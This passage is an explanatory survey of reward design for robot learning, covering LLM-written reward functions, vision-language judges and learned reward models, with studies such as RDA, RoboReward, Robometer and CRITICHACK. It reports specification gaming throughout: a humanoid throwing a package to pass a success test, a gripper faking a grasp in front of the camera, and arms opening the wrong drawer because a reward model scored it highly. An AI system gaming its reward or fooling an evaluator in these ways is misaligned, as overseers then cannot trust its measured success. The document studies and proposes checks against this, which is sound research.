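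Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the drafts in the main experiments. After a short training run, a program warned of reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. It warned that the shaping might be too weak if the average reward was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded. Haiku received the warnings with the training results and revised its code up to three times.

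The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over 10 runs. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it searches for a key along a corridor. In LavaGap, it has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. Reacher and FetchReach are the two arm tasks.

| Environment | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
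| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

On LavaGap, the agent did better without reward shaping than with either of Haiku's rewards. On Reacher, the revised reward was slightly worse than the first draft.

The drafts also differ in ways that averages don't show. On DoorKey, the first drafts' success rates had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most drafts either worked well or hardly at all. When the researchers trained five policies with each of five drafts, the choice of draft accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, though with so few drafts the true share could be as low as 66%. The Stanford students tested only one first draft per task, so another draft from the same prompt might have scored well above 14% on sliding.

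### How much the warnings helped

Besides the warnings, Haiku's revisions could have been better because the revision prompt listed common mistakes, which the first-draft prompt did not. When Haiku received only the training results, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list but not the warnings raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model in advance what usually goes wrong.

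In a stricter comparison, first drafts and revisions used the same full description of the environment and the same list of checks. Haiku, the larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each wrote rewards for DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Revision changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Opus 5's first drafts reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor. With the full description, none of the tested functions used a variable or action number that didn't exist.

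The warning about reward hacking has the same weakness as the students' correlation. High reward with little success may mean that the agent is exploiting the reward, or that it has so far learned only the early steps. In a small test with three runs per setting, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the warning off. The running and hopping tasks have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. The warning therefore appeared after every test, and Haiku responded by removing reward terms that had been working.

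## A humanoid that throws the package it was told to push

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what Eureka's number-only summaries can miss. A simulated humanoid was told to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a goal. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka's search with GPT-5, and the humanoid trained on the winning reward threw the package. Eureka's policies passed the success test in 95% of rollouts on this task, though the paper doesn't report how many of those rollouts involved a throw.

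Their remedy, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds a vision-language model (VLM) to monitor what each trained robot does. A VLM takes images as well as text.

### What the success test checks

The task comes from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot with two hands. The package is a cube with 80 cm sides that starts 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the goal. According to the constants in the printed code, it weighs about 2.6 kg, so throwing it takes little strength.

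The test passes when the horizontal distance between the package and the goal is under 10 cm. It doesn't check the package's height or speed, or whether the robot is touching it. A package in flight can therefore pass the test as it crosses above the goal. Passing ends the rollout immediately, so where the package lands doesn't matter.

HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. In the full version, the humanoid must put both hands behind the box and push it smoothly without losing its balance, but the success test checks none of these requirements.

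### How the agent revises a reward

RDA keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but organises it around parts of the instruction.

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at a picture of the scene, and splits the task into subtasks. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the box near the goal.
2. GPT-5 writes several reward functions, four per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
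3. SAC trains a policy with each reward function.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from three rollouts of each policy. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score in words.
5. The reward function whose policy has the highest average score goes forward. GPT-5 may reword one subtask to rule out behaviour it saw, and then writes new versions of the reward code.

A search lasts five rounds. For one humanoid task, it takes 240 to 360 GPU hours, nearly all of them used to train policies.

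Eureka picks its winner by task success, so a humanoid that throws the package can win. RDA picks by GPT-5's scores, and the same humanoid should lose points on the subtasks about hands and pushing.

### Paying only when both hands are at the box

In the round that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, the humanoid was leaning rather than throwing. It crouched, pressed its torso against the box and pushed it towards the goal. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to ask for both palms flat on the rear face. It then changed the reward code, which in simplified form became:

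```python
both_hands = min(left_hand_score, right_hand_score)
forward_reward = forward_motion * both_hands
progress_reward = closeness_to_goal * both_hands
```

Multiplying works like the "and" in the wheeled-robot tutorial, so moving the box earns almost no reward unless both hands are in place. The revision also uses the smaller of the two hand scores, whereas the printed first draft averaged them, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 now count as 0.1 instead of 0.5.

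These scores are labelled "contact" in the code, but they measure position. The environment's code gives GPT-5 the position of each hand but no reading of whether it touches the box. Each score is roughly e^(−5*d*), where *d* is the distance in metres from the hand to the middle of the rear face. A hand hovering 5 cm behind the middle scores 0.77, while a palm pressed to the box 15 cm to one side scores 0.46. Like the Lego brick's height, this distance is a substitute for what the reward's designer cares about.

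The revision should still discourage throwing, because a package one metre from the hands earns less than 1% of the forward reward. But the printed excerpt doesn't show any condition on the success bonus. If the bonus still depends only on the package's position, the humanoid can earn it by throwing.

The first draft also has the loophole that kept the butter robot beside the plate. The humanoid receives the 8-point success bonus only once, because success ends the rollout. By a rough calculation, it earns about 0.6 per step if it stands behind the box and holds it 12 cm from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.98, delaying the bonus by one step reduces its value by 0.16, so the humanoid earns more reward by waiting than by finishing.

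One of the printed analyses describes just such a rollout. The box came close to the goal, and the humanoid stayed pressed against it until time ran out. GPT-5 reported that the bonus never arrived, but not that finishing would have cut off the other rewards. (The reward terms in this analysis have different names from those in the printed draft, so the rollout may belong to another candidate.)

Later revisions evidently overcame this. The success rate on the package task reached 100% by the second round, when the humanoid was still leaning on the box. A VLM's rating of how well the humanoid's behavior matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

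### Success and agreement with the instruction

Lee and colleagues compared four sources of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on four tasks from HumanoidBench. They trained with each source three times per task. "Agreement" is a rating from 0 to 1 by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of how well videos of the robot match the instruction. "Success" is the share of rollouts that pass the benchmark's own test.

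| Source of the reward | ManiSkill agreement | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench agreement | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, shaped | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the paper reports 0.25 and 0.08 in its text but 0.16 and 0.05 in its chart. The table uses the chart's figures because they match the averages of the results for the four separate tasks.

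The sparse reward worked perfectly on two ManiSkill tasks, pushing and pulling a cube, and almost never on the other ten.

The human-written rewards were at a disadvantage that the table doesn't show. Each task had only one human-written reward, while each search tried 20 reward functions on a ManiSkill task and 40 on a HumanoidBench task. RDA could also continue training from the previous round's best policy. The humanoid policies trained for only 10 million steps per reward function, so some of the human-written rewards may have been sound but slow to learn from.

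On ManiSkill, RDA's higher success rate than Eureka's comes largely from plugging in a charger, where RDA succeeded in 67% of rollouts and every other method in none. Eureka did better at stacking cubes (100% against 67%) and inserting a peg (99% against 67%). Each task had three training runs, so a single failed run can account for a difference of that size.

One tabletop task shows a gap between test success and agreement similar to the package's. Eureka's arm always passed the test for standing a peg upright, but its agreement score was only 0.46, compared with 1.00 for RDA and 0.96 for the human-written reward. Lee and colleagues don't describe what the arm did differently.

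The HumanoidBench averages hide large differences between tasks.

| HumanoidBench task | RDA agreement | RDA success | Eureka agreement | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Score a basket | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

According to the project page for *RDA*, RDA is the only method that solves package delivery. Eureka also passed the success test nearly every time, so the claim is true only if solving the task includes following the instruction.

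### How far to trust the ratings

The basketball result is hard to believe. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's humanoid full marks, which the rating scale reserves for videos where the robot performs every action and reaches every goal, but the humanoid never passed the test. Lee and colleagues themselves report that the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring throws at the basket. Either GPT-4.1 gave full marks even though the humanoid didn't score, or the test failed to register a basket. Without this task, RDA's lead in agreement on HumanoidBench shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

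No person rated the videos, so the paper does not show how often people would agree with GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues chose it over GPT-5 to reduce the risk that a model would favour rewards it had helped to write. The two models could still miss the same errors, and RDA had already selected its policies using GPT-5's judgements of whether they looked right. On HumanoidBench, RDA did best on agreement and Eureka did best on success, in each case the kind of measure the search had selected by.

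The published scores also don't fit the scoring procedure that Lee and colleagues describe. They report 60 ratings from 1 to 5 for each task and method, with three policies, five videos per policy, and four ratings per video. They say they divided the average rating by 5, which can't give a score below 0.2, yet 19 of the 64 scores for individual tasks are lower. All 64 are also multiples of 1/24, rounded to two decimal places. Averaging six ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would produce that pattern, but averaging 60 would be very unlikely to.

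These problems matter less for the package result than for the averages, because the gap between 0.67 and 0.29 is large and the paper's pictures show the difference between pushing and throwing.

It's less clear that the improvement came from *seeing* the robot. On the package and charger tasks combined, continuing from earlier policies raised Eureka's agreement only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding GPT-5's analysis of the rollouts raised it to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks brought it to 0.84. But besides the images, GPT-5 receives the reward code and the value of every reward term over time, whereas Eureka's feedback contained only each term's mean, minimum and maximum. GPT-5's instructions tell it to use those values when scoring, and it justified the 0.5 for hand contact partly by citing hand-contact rewards of 0.14 and 0.25. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version of RDA with the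 step-by-step numbers and no images, which would show how much the images add.

### Gaming, or a condition nobody tested?

Throwing the package passes the success test but doesn't follow the instruction to push it. If the test is the specification, this is specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it. The project page for *RDA* calls such shortcuts reward hacking.

One could object that the robot didn't exploit anything. The benchmark's test checks whether the package is at the goal, and it was. Lee and colleagues added the requirements about hands and smooth pushing, then measured Eureka with the existing test. Even their full instruction ends with the statement that the task succeeds when the box is at the target.

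The objection holds for the robot but not for the search. GPT-5 received the whole instruction when it wrote Eureka's rewards, but the search chose among them using a success measure that covered only the last part of that instruction. The designers wanted the robot to push the package, so the measure was misspecified for their purpose, and selection favoured whatever behaviour reached the goal most reliably.

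The paper doesn't print the reward behind the throw, so it leaves open whether the policy gamed its *reward function*. Scoring a scripted push with that reward would help show whether the reward was wrong or the learner got stuck on a lower-scoring behavior.

A few lines of code could have ruled out this throw. The simulator records the package's height and velocity and the position of both hands, so the test could require the package to stay near the floor, move slowly and have a hand close by. Running Eureka with such a test would have been the most informative comparison, but Lee and colleagues didn't do it. The designer would still have to anticipate throwing, and then kicking and leaning. A judge that watches the rollouts can reject a behaviour nobody listed, if it detects it.

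### Other systems that watch the robot

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the hard part of the instruction is also how to do the task, because the driver must win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Eureka's, used a language model to write the rewards and a VLM to compare the trained drivers in pairs. A person then described the best driver's faults before the next round.

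In 74% of cases, the VLM made the same choice as people who knew the game, close to the 79% rate at which people agreed with each other. But the people had only the video, while the VLM also had the game's numerical data. With the data alone it matched people 71% of the time, and with the video alone only 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

Choosing the best driver was easier than saying what was wrong with it. When a person wrote the comments, all 10 searches ended with a driver that kept its collisions and time off the track within set limits, compared with only three when a language model wrote them. Ma and colleagues had added the limit on time off the track because some drivers gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

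They also tried to reject bad reward functions before training by checking whether each one ranked earlier drivers the way the VLM had. This check needed about 100 comparisons to predict the VLM's later choices clearly better than guessing, but a search collected at most 40.

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a similar loop for simulated bodies driven by muscles. A VLM criticises the trained body's motion from a video, and a language model revises the reward code. Like RDA's judge, the VLM receives the reward terms and their weights as well as the video.

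The clearest evidence that visual judges can be wrong comes from walking robots. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to watch each trained robot and kept a record of every reward tried, so that the search could return to an earlier reward when a revision made things worse. Three other VLMs rated the final policies, and a program measured the gait from the simulator's state. One policy from a rival method was supposed to trot, and it got 3.94 out of 5 from the VLMs but 0.0% from the program. Another got 4.61 from the VLMs and 9.8% from the program.

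The program multiplies scores for staying up, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a zero doesn't show which of them failed. The result still shows that three VLMs can rate a policy as acceptable when it fails badly on something measurable. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM scores alone can't establish correct coordination. In videos of three other tasks, people preferred *ROOT*'s robot in 51 to 63% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

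The record of past attempts appears to have helped more than the video. Across those three tasks, average gait accuracy fell from 51% to 11% without the record, and to 2% without either the record or the video feedback. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test the record without the video. They prompt the language model to trust the measured motion over the description of the video when the two conflict. They leave object handling to future work.

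## Rewards learned from camera images: the false grasp and the wrong drawer

RDA uses a model's ratings of rollouts to revise reward code, but a neural network's score can also be the reward itself. Then nobody has to write a formula for a grasp or an open drawer. The network learns from human judgements or labelled videos, and training changes the policy to increase the network's score.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

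In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or skips the pair. Three processes run at the same time:

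1. The policy acts in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from recent rollouts and shows them to the person. It favours pairs on which several versions of the reward network disagree.
3. The reward network adjusts to fit all the choices made so far.

To turn choices into numbers, the method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. If the network's rewards add up to R₁ over one clip and R₂ over the other, the predicted probability that a person chooses clip 1 is

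P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the network gives 2.0 to a clip in which a gripper closes on a ball and 1.0 to a clip in which it misses. The predicted probability that a person will choose the grasp is 0.73. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if they chose the grasp and 1.31 if they chose the miss. An unexpected choice therefore changes the network more. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a single mistake doesn't distort the reward too much.

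With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

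### The false grasp

The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The trick works because a single camera image gives little information about depth. If a ball is 1 metre from the camera, a gripper 80 cm away in the same line of sight hides the ball and looks only 25% larger than it would at the ball's distance. In a clip of a second or two, a person could easily mistake this for a grasp. Hovering in front of the ball is also much easier than closing two fingers around it, so the policy probably found the false grasp first. Once people preferred those clips to ones with the gripper elsewhere, the reward network learned to score the false grasp highly.

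The designers of the Lego task chose a brick's height as a substitute for holding it. Here the substitute was the hand overlapping the object in the camera image, and nobody chose it. The judges mistook this overlap for a grasp, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the error.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges estimate depth. The learning method stayed the same. The post includes an animation of the behaviour but no failure rate before or after the fix, so the case shows only that the behaviour can occur.

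### Reward models for many tasks

In the 2017 method, people keep judging new clips, so they can correct a bad behaviour once they notice it. Newer reward models learn from large collections of robot videos. They take a video and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" and return a score. Engineers can use them on new tasks without collecting more judgements.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs to rate finished rollouts from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with instructions, written by language models, that the robot had not carried out. They call the second method the inverse of hindsight replay, which turns failures into successes. On 2,831 examples checked by people, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off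 by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error of the 22 models they tested.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot. Its model estimates how far the task has progressed at each image and how likely it is to be complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better. It learns this from comparisons, as in 2017, but the researchers built the pairs from existing data instead of asking people. They paired successes with failures, videos with partly rewound copies, and videos that match the instruction with videos of another task. They set the target progress for the other task's video to zero, so that doing the wrong task well should receive no reward.

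Both teams report errors in models of this kind. Lee and colleagues show three by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which a drawer stayed shut and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. When asked to describe the video of the shut drawer, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it should have been lying on. A physical arm's success rate at placing the monkey rose from 5% to 75% when a person gave the rewards, but only to 50% when RoboReward did. The researchers think that similar false scores help explain the difference.

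Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score when a robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the rollout early and reinforced the mistake. In their test on a physical arm, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They report that the arm trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. They also warn that Robometer may misjudge rare or subtle failures, and that it can't detect contact forces or an insecure grip until the effect is visible.

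### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer. In their main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counts as a wrong-drawer opening if the arm has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

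The researchers first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of rollouts and the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it with PPO for 5,040 more rollouts. After each one, Robometer received eight images and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success at the last image was the only reward. For comparison, they repeated the training with RoboReward-8B and with the simulator's completion signal, which rises as the middle drawer opens, up to 54 mm. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

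| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Every run with either reward model increased both outcomes. With the completion signal, the change in wrong-drawer openings is small enough to be due to chance. The starting policy, the task and the learning algorithm were the same in all runs, so the difference comes from the reward.

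The success figures also overstate how well Robometer did, because a rollout counts as a success even if the arm opens both drawers. Luo and colleagues later added three more runs for Robometer and three for the completion signal. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase (5.1 points) came from rollouts in which the arm also pulled out the upper drawer. With the completion signal, success rose by 14.5 points, and 3.7 of those came from such rollouts.

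The researchers then tested the policies on a physical Franka arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials, and the rows for trained policies combine three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates differed by 14.2 points, which is consistent with the simulation, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. Robometer's scoring error also appears in real images. On videos of the starting policy's trials, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer openings, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. The first two averages come from only 10 wrong-drawer openings and 13 successes.

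### Why the usual checks missed it

Before training with a reward model, an engineer would normally check that it scores successes higher than failures. Lee and colleagues provide some support for this check. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on recorded rollouts led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. During training, the engineer would also check that the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks in the drawer task.

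The *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On 512 rollouts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer openings.

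The overall figure hides the problem because wrong-drawer openings were a small share of the failures. Of 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings. In most of the other 352 the arm made little progress, and for these the AUROC was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the first term would be zero and the total would still be 0.76.

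Luo and colleagues rescored recorded images under different instructions to find out what the scores depend on. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", rollouts in which the arm had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than under the correct instruction, and wrong-drawer openings averaged 0.60. The score depends on whether a drawer opened but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same problem. Under "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to rollouts with the middle drawer open and 4.83 to those with the top drawer open.

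One possible reason is that Robometer's mismatched examples come from all over its dataset. Most of them probably show a different scene or action, so the model could learn to reject them without using a word like "middle". This might also explain why the arm in Liang and colleagues' test learned to leave the wrong object alone, if the objects there looked less alike than two drawers of one cabinet. But RoboReward's rewritten instructions refer to objects visible in the same video, so some examples of this kind are evidently not enough. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

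### How training reweights outcomes

The success rate rose because training replaced rollouts that made little progress with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues explain this with a known result about training that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting policy. The best solution multiplies each rollout's probability under the starting policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

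The following example uses invented scores, shares close to those of the starting policy, and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.564 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.421 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 46% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.828. Wrong-drawer openings become more common even though they score lower than successes, because they still score above the average over all rollouts, which is only about 0.25. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above that overall average.

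The starting policy therefore matters as much as the reward model. Suppose a policy already succeeds 80% of the time, and half of its failures are wrong-drawer openings. With the same scores and the same β, wrong-drawer openings would stay at about 10% of rollouts, because few low-scoring rollouts are left to replace.

A smaller β lets training move the policy further, and the result then depends on which outcome scores highest. The next table compares the scores above with a case in which wrong-drawer openings score 0.65, slightly more than successes.

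| β | Success, if wrong drawer scores 0.55 | Wrong drawer | Success, if wrong drawer scores 0.65 | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

Strong enough training eventually removes the wrong-drawer openings if they score lower than successes, but if they score higher, the success rate first rises and then collapses. Two of Luo and colleagues' runs ended in such a collapse. Both used a restricted form of training in which the policy stayed fixed and the algorithm could only choose among 24 sets of random numbers that the policy turns into movements. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-drawer openings rose from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 10 to 4. An engineer who watched the success rate would at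 least have noticed these two collapses.

The rule is only approximate for ordinary training, because a policy can learn movements it never made before. When the researchers reweighted the actual starting rollouts, the rule predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer openings, compared with 10.2 measured over the eight runs. They needed to know how much the Robometer score had risen during training to set β for that calculation, so before training the rule predicts only the direction of the change.

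### Predicting the wrong stack

Luo and colleagues tested such predictions on a second task, in which the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that used each cube half the time, and it chose between the cubes by position. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaces a correct one, so in this case the rule compares the average scores of wrong and correct stacks.

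Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of two positions, regardless of which cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted that a near-red decoy would lead to more wrong stacks only when it was in the second position. In a third set-up, the policy trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one better than it did the near-red cube, and the combined scores were higher for the red cube's position.

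| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | More | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red, or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. Success reached 88% with the red cube in the second position and 84% in the third set-up. The first two rows differ only in that the cubes swapped places, and in both, training increased stacks from the second position. An engineer who tested only the second row would have seen excellent results and had no reason to suspect that Robometer was rewarding a position.

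The researchers propose this comparison as a routine check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the rollouts with the reward model, and looks at whether wrong-object failures score above the rollouts they could replace. The check was correct in all nine studies where they applied it, although they made two of the predictions after training. It needed 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But somebody has to think of the wrong-object failures before labelling them, and a person who mistook the false grasp for a real one would also have labelled it a success.

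### Repairing the reward by redrawing the images

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated rollout, a program copies the simulator's state, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new images show that drawer closed, so the arm appears to have achieved nothing.

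On the starting policy's rollouts, the repair reduced Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking set-up where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

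Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved, failed on the drawer task because arms that succeeded also nudged the other drawers. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction made the results worse, since Robometer gives the two instructions nearly the same score.

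For these two tasks, anyone with access to the simulator's state could use its completion signal as the reward instead. The repair is more useful when a success test is hard to write but the objects named in the instruction are easy to list. However, the reset hides everything the robot does to other objects, so an arm that knocks over a glass while opening the drawer loses no reward. If the robot has to lift an unnamed lid to reach something, the reset puts the lid back in the images. The repair also would not prevent a false grasp, where the gripper hovers in front of the object it was told to pick up.

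The study covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its physical trials cover only the drawer task. Both tasks put an object similar to the target within the arm's reach, and the starting policies already handled the wrong object in 14 to 20% of rollouts. In the restricted form of training, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs with Robometer or an older image-based reward. Because the scenes were built to make this mistake possible, we can't infer from that proportion how often reward models cause it elsewhere.
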